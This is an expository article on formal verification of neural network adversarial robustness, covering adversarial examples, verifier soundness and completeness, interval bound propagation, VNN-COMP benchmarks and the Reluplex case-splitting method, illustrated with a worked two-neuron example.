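# Adversarial robustness in the formal verification of neural networks, and the tools that check it

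## What it means to prove a network robust

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set. The techniques come largely from methods for checking ordinary software. The property researchers verify most often, local adversarial robustness, comes from machine learning and requires that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. Programs called verifiers attempt these proofs. They take a network and a property and return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Since 2020 their developers have compared them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP.

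Most of the networks concerned are classifiers, which turn a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into one score per class and output the class with the highest score. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. Because this accuracy is an average over a finite sample, it doesn't show how the network behaves on inputs very close to the sampled ones, where networks turned out to behave strangely.

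### Adversarial examples, and attacks that fail

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly. A person could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 such images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The team named these inputs adversarial examples.

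To find one, they searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network assign a given wrong label to x + r, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this optimisation problem exactly was too hard, so they used a standard optimiser to approximate the answer. This produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks other than their target. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the share ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

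Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the target network's accuracy on MNIST digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Sampling at random around an image is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples.

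In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to their largely linear behaviour, and used this explanation to derive a fast way to generate such examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common stronger attack, takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. After each step it moves the result back inside the permitted range if it has left, and it usually restarts from several random points.

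A successful attack proves that a network is not robust by producing an input that it misclassifies, but a failed attack proves very little. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked one image of an "eight" with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, allowing every pixel to change by at most 0.1. The network, which they had trained for robustness, still classified the image as an "eight". An exact solver then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a "two". That image was in a corner of the permitted region, and over much of the region the gradient did not point towards it.

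Such misses can be common. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact method on several networks. Under PGD with a limit of 0.4 per pixel, one MNIST classifier gave a wrong answer on 39.22% of the test images. The true figure was 48.98%, so nearly one image in ten withstood PGD but was not robust. At a limit of 0.1, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 4.11% and 4.38%. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the permitted range. Networks can even be built to make attacks fail. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples, each meant to stay hidden from ordinary attacks.

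### The property in symbols

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. In the standard case, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out compactly, the layers are of two kinds. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. An activation layer applies a simple function to each number separately, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

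ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A network with one hidden layer computes s(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where s(x) is the list of class scores. Deeper networks add more hidden layers of the same form.

"Small change" needs a measure. The usual one is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature. The inputs within a perturbation radius ε of x form the ℓ∞ ball around x:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, that is, |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j

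This ball is a box, because all the features can change at once and independently of one another. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. That is too many to check one by one, and checking them all would still not be enough, since the worst point for a network can lie between corners.

Write t for the correct class and i for a rival. The margin against i is sₜ(x′) − sᵢ(x′). The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if every margin stays positive throughout the box:

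sₜ(x′) − sᵢ(x′) > 0 for every i ≠ t and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Equivalently, the smallest margin in the box is positive. A verifier can prove robustness by finding a positive lower bound on this margin, without computing the exact minimum.

The definition covers one input and one radius. Robustness at one photograph does not imply robustness at another, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. Papers also differ on what t stands for. Tjeng and colleagues use the true label, while De Palma and colleagues use the network's answer on the unperturbed input, which means a network can count as robust on an input it misclassifies. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a proof at a negligible radius reflects little real robustness,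 and that at a large enough radius the correct answer for the altered input may be different.

### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The input of interest is the point (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so each input ranges over [−1, 1]. The hidden layer computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

and applies ReLU to each. There are two classes. Class B scores ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and class A scores a constant c, whatever the input. At (0, 0) class B scores 0, so for any positive c the network answers A. The only margin is c minus the score of B, and the network is robust exactly when B's score stays below c over the whole square.

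The true maximum of B is 2. The sum of the two ReLUs equals the largest of 0, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂, which in terms of the inputs are 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and 2x₁ reaches 2 at (1, 0).

With c = 2.5, the network is robust because the margin never falls below 0.5. It is not robust with c = 1.5, because at (1, 0) class B scores 2, the margin is −0.5, and the predicted class changes to B. The point (1, 0) is a counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the property fails, and a counterexample to a robustness property is an adversarial example.

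### Searching for a violation

Robustness is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and verifiers usually check it by searching for an input that violates it. Tjeng and colleagues state that a network is robust at x if and only if no permitted x′ gives any wrong class a higher score than the correct one. For a ten-digit classifier, the query is that x′ lies in the box of permitted inputs and at least one of the nine wrong classes outscores the correct one.

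A query is satisfiable, or "sat", if something meets all its conditions, and unsatisfiable, or "unsat", if nothing does. Because the query describes a violation of the property, "unsat" means that the verifier has proved the property, and "sat" means that it has found a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states this convention in the competition's rules.

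In practice a verifier reads two files, one in the ONNX format, which holds the network, and one in the VNN-LIB format, which holds the query. In the notation that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, use to illustrate the first version of the format, X stands for inputs and Y for outputs. With Y0 as the score of class A and Y1 as the score of class B, the query for the two-neuron example takes three lines:

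```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first two lines describe the square, and the third describes the failure, which includes a tie. The constant c does not appear because it is part of the network. The correct answer is "unsat" for c = 2.5 and "sat" for c = 1.5, where one possible witness is X0 = 1 and X1 = 0.

A "sat" answer is easier for others to check than an "unsat" answer, because it comes with an input. Running the network on that input quickly confirms or refutes the answer, and the competition's organisers check "sat" answers this way. An "unsat" answer normally comes with no comparable evidence, so its reliability depends on the verifier.

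### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. De Palma and colleagues treat a verifier as a function that returns 1 for "proved", −1 for "counterexample found" and 0 for "inconclusive", so a complete verifier never returns 0.

Papers differ in which errors they call false positives and which they call false negatives. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as the absence of false positives, whereas Meng and colleagues describe a sound verifier as one that avoids false negatives. They mean the same thing, because *FAME* counts a proof as the positive result, while Meng and colleagues count a detected violation as positive.

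SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, is not sound. It treats the network as a black box, evaluates it at many well-spread points, and then uses optimisers to push the outputs towards their extremes. If the range of outputs it observes excludes a violation, it answers "unsat". But the true range may be wider and include a violation that the search missed. Suppose a verifier tested the two-neuron network with c = 1.5 only at the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Class B scores 0, 1, 1 and 0 there, always below 1.5, but the verifier would be wrong to answer "unsat". SobolBox searches much more thoroughly than this, and its developer calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

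SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline from the same competition, is incomplete. It first runs a PGD attack. If the attack fails, it computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs and returns "unsat" if they rule out a violation. If they don't, it returns "unknown" and stops. In the main track of the competition it returned 544 "unsat" results, against 1,982 from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Loose bounds may not explain the whole difference, since the organisers list SuperSimple as taking part in 17 benchmarks (sets of related problems) and α,β-CROWN in 24.

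The competition's error counts are a weak guide to which tools are sound. Ladner and colleagues list 14 errors for SuperSimple and two for SobolBox, but the category includes missing counterexample files as well as wrong answers. A false "unsat" is also usually discovered only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Soundness is primarily a property of a method, and a program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The method is also sound only relative to a mathematical model. Many proofs treat the network as computing with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the resulting gap.

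Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is hard to build a program that is sound and complete and also finishes in reasonable time. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Meng and colleagues observe that tools therefore give up soundness, completeness or speed. Early tools tended to give up speed, and later ones completeness.

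A time limit blurs the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier but stopped it after 20 minutes per image. For some MNIST networks, it resolved every test image. For another, it could establish only that the share of images with an adversarial example lay between 14.36% and 30.81%. A complete verifier still has the advantage that it can resolve more images if given more time.

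### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed bounds by carrying a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, and Gowal and colleagues say it takes about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

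For an affine layer it is convenient to describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. The layer transforms them as follows, where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed:

new midpoint = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

Using the absolute values of the weights accounts for the worst case, in which every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. ReLU never decreases, so interval bound propagation (IBP) applies it to both ends of the range.

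In the two-neuron network, each input has midpoint 0 and half-width 1. Both z₁ and z₂ then have midpoint 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies in [−2, 2]. Both neurons are called unstable because these ranges include negative and positive values. After ReLU, each neuron lies in [0, 2], and adding the two ranges gives a range of [0, 4] for the score of B.

| Quantity | Range from IBP | True range |
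|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂, each | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), each | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Score of B | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| Margin with c = 2.5 | [−1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| Margin with c = 1.5 | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |

When c = 2.5, the network is robust, but IBP cannot prove it because its lower bound on the margin is −1.5. When c = 1.5, the network is not robust, and IBP's lower bound is again negative. A negative lower bound is not a counterexample, so IBP returns "unknown" in both cases and cannot distinguish the robust network from the non-robust one. If c were 4.5, the lower bound would be 0.5, which would prove the network robust.

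The error enters at the last step, and every range up to that point is exact. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is optimal for the first layer because the inputs vary independently. The hidden neurons, however, do not vary independently. For z₁ to reach 2, both inputs must equal 1, which makes z₂ equal 0. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, their sum cannot exceed 2. IBP ignores this constraint and allows both neurons to equal 2 at once, which would require x₁ = 2, outside the input square. The reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond of area 8, which IBP replaces with the surrounding square of area 16.

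A relaxation is a set that contains every output the network can produce, and usually others. Verifying the property on the relaxation is sound because if no point in it violates the property, no output of the network can. If some point does violate the property, it may be one the network never produces, so checking the relaxation alone cannot establish whether the network itself violates the property. In deeper networks, each layer's relaxation builds on the extra points from the previous layer, so the imprecision accumulates.

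IBP's loose bounds also shrink the radius it can prove. If each input ranges over [−ε, ε], the true maximum of B is 2ε and the IBP bound is 4ε. With c = 2.5, the network is robust for every radius below 1.25, but IBP can prove this only below half that radius, 0.625. Gaps of that size occur in real networks, even with better bounds than IBP's. When Tjeng and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST classifiers, the best guarantee from the incomplete verifiers in their comparison was less than half the true distance.

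Some of the looseness is avoidable. If two classes' scores depend on the same hidden neurons, bounding the scores separately and then subtracting treats each shared neuron as if it could be high for one class and low for the other. Gowal and colleagues remove this error by folding the subtraction into the final layer and bounding the margin directly. This does not help in the two-neuron example, where the score of A is constant.

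How much precision IBP loses depends heavily on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to make IBP's bounds tight, then compared IBP with a much slower check built on an exact solver. On 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.1, IBP failed to certify 2.92% and the slower check 2.23%, a difference of 69 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at radius 2/255, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. Even with a network trained to suit it, IBP failed to certify about 590 images in 10,000 that the slower check could prove robust.

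## Why robustness became the property most often verified

Surveys agree that researchers verify robustness more often than any other property, though most give an impression rather than a count. Meng and colleagues call it the most discussed property so far. They collected 39 research works, but they chose works whose main contribution was robustness verification, so that number doesn't measure robustness's share of the field. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes "an insane amount of work" on robustness, particularly for image recognition. According to *Vehicle* (2022), a paper on linking verifiers to theorem provers, most work with verifiers has focused on robustness.

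The problems researchers use to test their tools give better evidence. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, catalogued 17 benchmarks from earlier verification papers and the first VNN-COMP. Of the 6,631 properties in their table, 6,099 (92%) concern robustness.

### A count of the 2026 benchmarks

The following totals give a more recent count, from VNN-COMP 2026. They are based on the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the regular track. A benchmark is counted here as robustness if every instance starts from one labelled example, allows a stated set of variations on it, and requires the network's answer to stay correct for all of them.

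| What the benchmark checks | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: image classifiers, changes to pixels | 7 | 903 |
| Robustness: other data, variations or tasks | 5 | 1,474 |
| Robustness mixed with other or synthetic properties | 3 | 242 |
| Other properties | 9 | 754 |
| Total | 24 | 3,373 |

Robustness therefore accounts for half the benchmarks and 70% of the instances (2,377). The sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP supplies 1,080 of those instances, and without it the share falls to 57%. The total also includes 150 instances from MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark for which the organisers had no description. If MalBeWare's property is not robustness, the count falls to 11 benchmarks and 2,227 instances.

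Other borderline cases affect the count less. Two benchmarks, on image generation and power grids, vary the input around a chosen point but restrict a numerical output instead of a label, and including them would add 90 instances. Shriver and colleagues count as robustness four of the ten properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The competition checks each of those four on a single network, so reclassifying them would move only four instances.

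Robustness remains the largest category under all these choices, but 70% is well below the earlier 92%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shriver and colleagues count a property once even if researchers check it on many networks. The competition's selection also reflects the interests of the people who build verifiers, since a benchmark enters the regular track when at least half of the participants vote for it. Participants admitted 24 benchmarks this way in 2026, up from 16 the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

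### What makes robustness convenient

A labelled example and a radius form a complete robustness specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) stresses that robustness yields a formal specification. Producing one takes no expert in the network's subject, because the label already gives the right answer, so researchers can generate specifications in bulk. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University took all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, ran a verifier on the resulting 60,000 properties, and picked 60 of varying difficulty. A traffic-sign benchmark has 45 specifications, made from three images for each of three networks at five radii.

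Other properties take more work. Writing a safety property for ACAS Xu requires knowing which advice would be dangerous in which situation. The power-grid benchmark is meant to check whether a network's predictions obey physical and operating limits, but the first version of VNN-LIB can't express the trigonometric functions involved, so the benchmark builds the calculation into the network itself. Researchers working on networks for database systems replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network because verifiers couldn't handle the switching between them.

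Robustness researchers also had public material to use from the start. Image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with labels, and many research groups publish networks trained on them, so two teams can easily test their verifiers on the same problems. By contrast, the safeNLP survey of earlier work on verifying language classifiers found no commonly accepted benchmarks, and each group had set up its experiments differently, which made the results hard to compare.

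Adversarial attacks help too, because they give verifiers a quick way to find counterexamples and benchmark designers a way to control difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark from vision transformers, a type of image network, and kept only hard instances. They discarded every image for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image that a simple bounding method could already prove robust. The team acknowledges that, with nearly all the known counterexamples gone, the benchmark can hardly expose a verifier that wrongly answers "unsat". In their CIFAR-100 benchmark, they kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch such errors.

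Finally, research on verifying properties of neural networks began with robustness, according to Meng and colleagues. Developers of later verifiers therefore already had data and networks to test on, and attacks and rival tools to compare with. Each new tool evaluated on robustness made it a more natural choice for the next.

### Turning other properties into robustness

Many other properties can be rewritten as robustness properties, so robustness tools can check them. Shriver and colleagues automated this rewriting. Their method adds layers before and after the network, making a larger network with two classes, "fine" and "violation". The original property holds exactly when the larger network classifies every permitted input as "fine".

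One example is the property that the two-neuron network's score for class B, written y, satisfies y < x₁ + 0.5 everywhere in the square. This is not a robustness property, because it compares an output with an input and does not involve the predicted class. The method converts it in three steps.

1. A new first layer takes inputs u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1, and stretches them to the original square: x₁ = 2u₁ − 1 and x₂ = 2u₂ − 1.
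2. The original network computes y, while a copy of x₁ passes unchanged to the end.
3. New final layers give "fine" the score ReLU(x₁ + 0.5 − y) and "violation" the constant score 0. A tie counts as a violation.

"Fine" scores above 0 exactly where the property holds. At u = (0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to x = (0, 0), it scores 0.5. At u = (1, 0.5), which corresponds to x = (1, 0), y is 2, so "fine" scores ReLU(−0.5) = 0 and the answer changes to "violation". The property is therefore false, and an attack on the larger network can show this by finding an ordinary adversarial example. The property y < x₁ + 1.5 would hold, because y − x₁ always equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at most 1. "Fine" would then never score below 0.5.

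When a violation requires several conditions at once, each condition gets its own ReLU neuron, which outputs 0 only when the condition is met. The sum of these outputs goes to "fine" and is 0 only when all the conditions are met. If the property can be violated in several ways, the method builds a separate network for each. Shriver and colleagues illustrate this with DroNet, a network that steers a drone using camera images of 200 by 200 pixels. The property is that whenever DroNet predicts a collision probability of at most 0.1, its steering angle stays within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The angle can be too large in either direction, so the method produces two robustness problems.

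The method requires conditions in the form of linear inequalities. This form fully covered 16 of the 17 earlier benchmarks. The exception was a cruise-control system whose property concerns behaviour over time.

In the experiments, the rewriting helped most on larger networks. Shriver and colleagues posed 100 problems about two versions of DAVE, a self-driving network. Five adversarial attacks and a random tester together found 82 violations. The verifiers found 33, all of which the attacks had also found. On ten properties of DroNet, PGD found a violation every time, while the verifiers couldn't process the network's architecture.

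These results concern the search for violations. Proving a rewritten property may be harder, because its "ball" is the whole range of permitted inputs, with radius 0.5 around the centre of the unit cube. Bounds that are tight for a small change to one image may be far too loose over a region that large.

The technique is still in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF, the tool Shriver and colleagues built, to search for unsafe behaviour. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the DNNF team describes it as a tool that searches for counterexamples but never proves a property. However, verifiers now depend less on such rewriting, since VNN-LIB lets users state many other properties directly. This rewriting therefore helps explain how robustness tools came to serve other purposes, but probably contributes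 little to robustness's lead in current benchmarks.

### Four meanings of robustness

Papers use the word "robustness" for several requirements. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four, each of which must hold for every input within ε of a given input x.

| Notion | Requirement | Extra parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score | None |
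| Strong classification robustness | The true class has a probability above η | η |
| Standard robustness | The output differs from the output at x by at most δ | δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output differs from the output at x by at most L times the input's distance from x | L |

Classification robustness is the local robustness defined earlier, with the true label as the required answer. Strong classification robustness implies it when η is above one half, because two classes can't both have more than half the probability. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since no input in the ball is further than ε from x. Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to change by δ even when the input has hardly changed.

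Neither classification notion implies standard or Lipschitz robustness, and neither follows from them. The two-neuron network shows why. At a distance d from (0, 0), the score of B is at most 2d, and the score of A never changes. If output change is measured by the largest change in any score, the network is Lipschitz robust with L = 2 and standard robust with δ = 2 for any c. But classification robustness holds for c = 2.5 and fails for c = 1.5. If c = 2.5 and δ is tightened to 1, classification robustness still holds, but standard robustness fails because the score of B can rise by 2.

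Casadio and colleagues consider a handwritten digit that a network labels "7" with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label becomes "9" and classification robustness fails, although the output has barely changed. If the change raises it to 91%, the label stays "7" and classification robustness holds, despite the large jump in confidence. They argue that standard robustness is the better criterion in both cases.

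They also tested how training for one notion of robustness affects the others. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images at radius 0.1. With ordinary training, Marabou proved classification robustness for 1.5% of the images and standard robustness for 0.5%. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised classification robustness to 34% and standard robustness to 100%, but no network achieved Lipschitz robustness on any image. On traffic signs, the same training brought standard robustness to 97% but classification robustness to only 4.5%, so a network can do very well on one notion and poorly on another.

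Classification robustness has stayed the usual choice partly because it is the easiest to interpret. Its only numerical parameter is the radius, and a guarantee that the label won't change is easy to understand. To choose δ or L, a user has to decide how much the scores may change, and for L also how that change should relate to a distance between images. Casadio and colleagues rate it the most interpretable of the four properties, but advise against it where possible because it can impose contradictory requirements near a boundary between classes.

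### Objections and replies

Users of a classifier want it to ignore changes that make no difference to a person, but an ℓ∞ ball matches those changes poorly. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which puts the new image far outside any usual radius, although nobody would read the digit differently. The ball also contains speckled noise that a camera would rarely produce. Casadio and colleagues themselves call pixel-by-pixel distance crude.

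The ball can still be useful as a minimum test, because a network that changes its answer after an invisible change usually has a fault, whatever else people mean by "looks the same". Verifiers can also check input sets that aren't defined by a fixed radius. In three of the 12 robustness benchmarks in the 2026 count (1,252 instances in total), the set comes from reworded sentences, camera movements or distortions produced by another network. For safeNLP, the proposers generated variations of each sentence that kept its meaning, converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. Such sets follow meaning more closely than a pixel ball does, but the guarantee then depends on how well the chosen variations represent the ones that users will meet.

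Another objection is that each proof covers a single ball, and on MNIST the balls don't touch at common radii. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour and found that the closest pair was 0.33 apart. At any radius below 0.165, no two test images have overlapping balls, so proofs for the whole test set cover 10,000 separate regions and none of the space between them.

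Global robustness would close these gaps by requiring stability around every possible input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that this is much harder to verify, and that existing global verifiers can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can. A global requirement that the label never changes would also rule out every useful classifier. If a classifier gives different answers for two inputs, the answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them, and inputs next to that point can't be robust. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem because they limit how fast the scores move and allow the label to change. Casadio and colleagues therefore describe these two as desirable everywhere, and the two classification notions as desirable only away from class boundaries.

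Group verification is a more modest response that reduces the computation needed to check many inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier, BaVerLy, that analyses the ball around each input separately through the first layers of the network, then combines balls that activate similar neurons. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the batch is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy analyses one suspect ball alone and continues with the rest. Large batches can combine dissimilar balls, which creates more unstable neurons and can make the joint proof slower than separate ones. BaVerLy therefore learns a suitable batch size as it runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the analysis time from 24 hours to six.

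A faster check still gives no guarantee for an input outside the set, but it makes it practical to check samples large enough to support statistical conclusions. Certified accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen images estimates certified accuracy on new images from the same source, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The estimate doesn't apply to images from a different source, and it doesn't show whether a particular new image is robust.

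If the correct label changes somewhere within the ball, a proof of robustness guarantees that the network gets some inputs wrong. Direct evidence on this is lacking because nobody can inspect every image in a ball, but researchers have examined the counterexamples that verifiers report. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how often the network's new answer is reasonable. One of their examples is a "0" that also resembles a "6". After a small change, the network answers "6" and the verifier reports a violation, although a person might accept either answer. The paper calls such a case a false positive.

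The paper's experiments used α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at radii 0.03 and 0.05 and on three CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.03, with about 1,000 images each time. People couldn't judge thousands of counterexamples, so a panel of other classifiers did, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label normally counted as acceptable if about 30% of the panel chose it. By this test, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline rates, 6.9% and 1.95%, match the results for only one network on each dataset.

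The panel was sometimes wrong. When Afzal and colleagues checked the 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network at radius 0.03, they rejected 13 of the panel's 48 false positives and added 44 that it had missed. That gives 79 false positives, or 11.4%, though they report 12.86%, which doesn't match these counts. The same check on a CIFAR-10 network found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%. Most reported violations were therefore real errors, but in about one in nine of the MNIST cases the network's answer was arguably defensible.

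For all three MNIST networks, the panel found a smaller share of false positives at a radius of 0.05 than at 0.03. This may be because an image that already resembles two digits needs only a slight change to cross the boundary, while a larger ball brings in more clear mistakes. Balls around MNIST images do not overlap below a radius of 0.165, so the specification does not contradict itself by requiring two labels for the same point, although a single label may still not fit everything in a ball.

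Afzal and colleagues then changed the property so that the network could give any label the panel accepted for the original image. For the MNIST network they had checked by hand, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. Across the six combinations of MNIST network and radius, the number of images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The drawback is that the specification now depends on nine other networks, whereas the original needed only a label and a radius.

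## Marabou and NeuralSAT, which search through cases

Exact analysis of a ReLU network is hard because each unstable neuron can either output zero or pass its input on unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which of these every neuron does, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to maximise over a box. Marabou and NeuralSAT both search through these choices, and much of their design serves to skip as many as possible. Marabou descends from Reluplex, a verifier that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced and tested on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

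### The ACAS Xu networks

An early version of ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft, kept its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount of memory for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested such systems on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a bad answer between the simulated cases.

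Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs.

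Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Under Property 3, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is much slower than the aircraft and at least 55,948 feet (about 17 kilometres) away. Unlike local robustness, these properties apply to whole regions of the input space that are not centred on a labelled example.

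### The two-neuron network by cases

The two-neuron example has only four combinations of rules, so every case can be solved by hand. In each case, the signs of z₁ and z₂ determine a linear formula for the score of class B. Maximising that formula over the part of the square where those signs apply is a linear program, because the formula is linear and the region is defined by linear inequalities.

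| z₁ | z₂ | Score of B | Maximum | One place it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | (1, 0) |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The largest of the four maxima is 2, the true maximum. This proves robustness for c = 2.5, where interval bounds returned "unknown", and gives counterexamples for c = 1.5. But the number of cases doubles with every unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to solve one at a time.

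### How Reluplex postpones the cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex searches for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its limits. The equations hold throughout the search, but variables may temporarily fall outside their limits. The algorithm corrects one variable at a time, and each correction changes other variables because the equations link them. If a variable is outside its limits and no allowed change to the others can bring it back, there is no solution.

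Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. To repair a mismatch, it changes one variable to match the other. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times, a threshold the team chose by experiment.

The two-neuron network with c = 1.5 shows how this can avoid cases altogether. Write h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two neurons and y for the score of B, so that y = h₁ + h₂. A violation needs y ≥ 1.5. One possible run starts with every variable at zero:

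| Repair | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change z₁ to match h₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bring x₁ back to its limit of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change h₂ to match z₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change h₁ to match z₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

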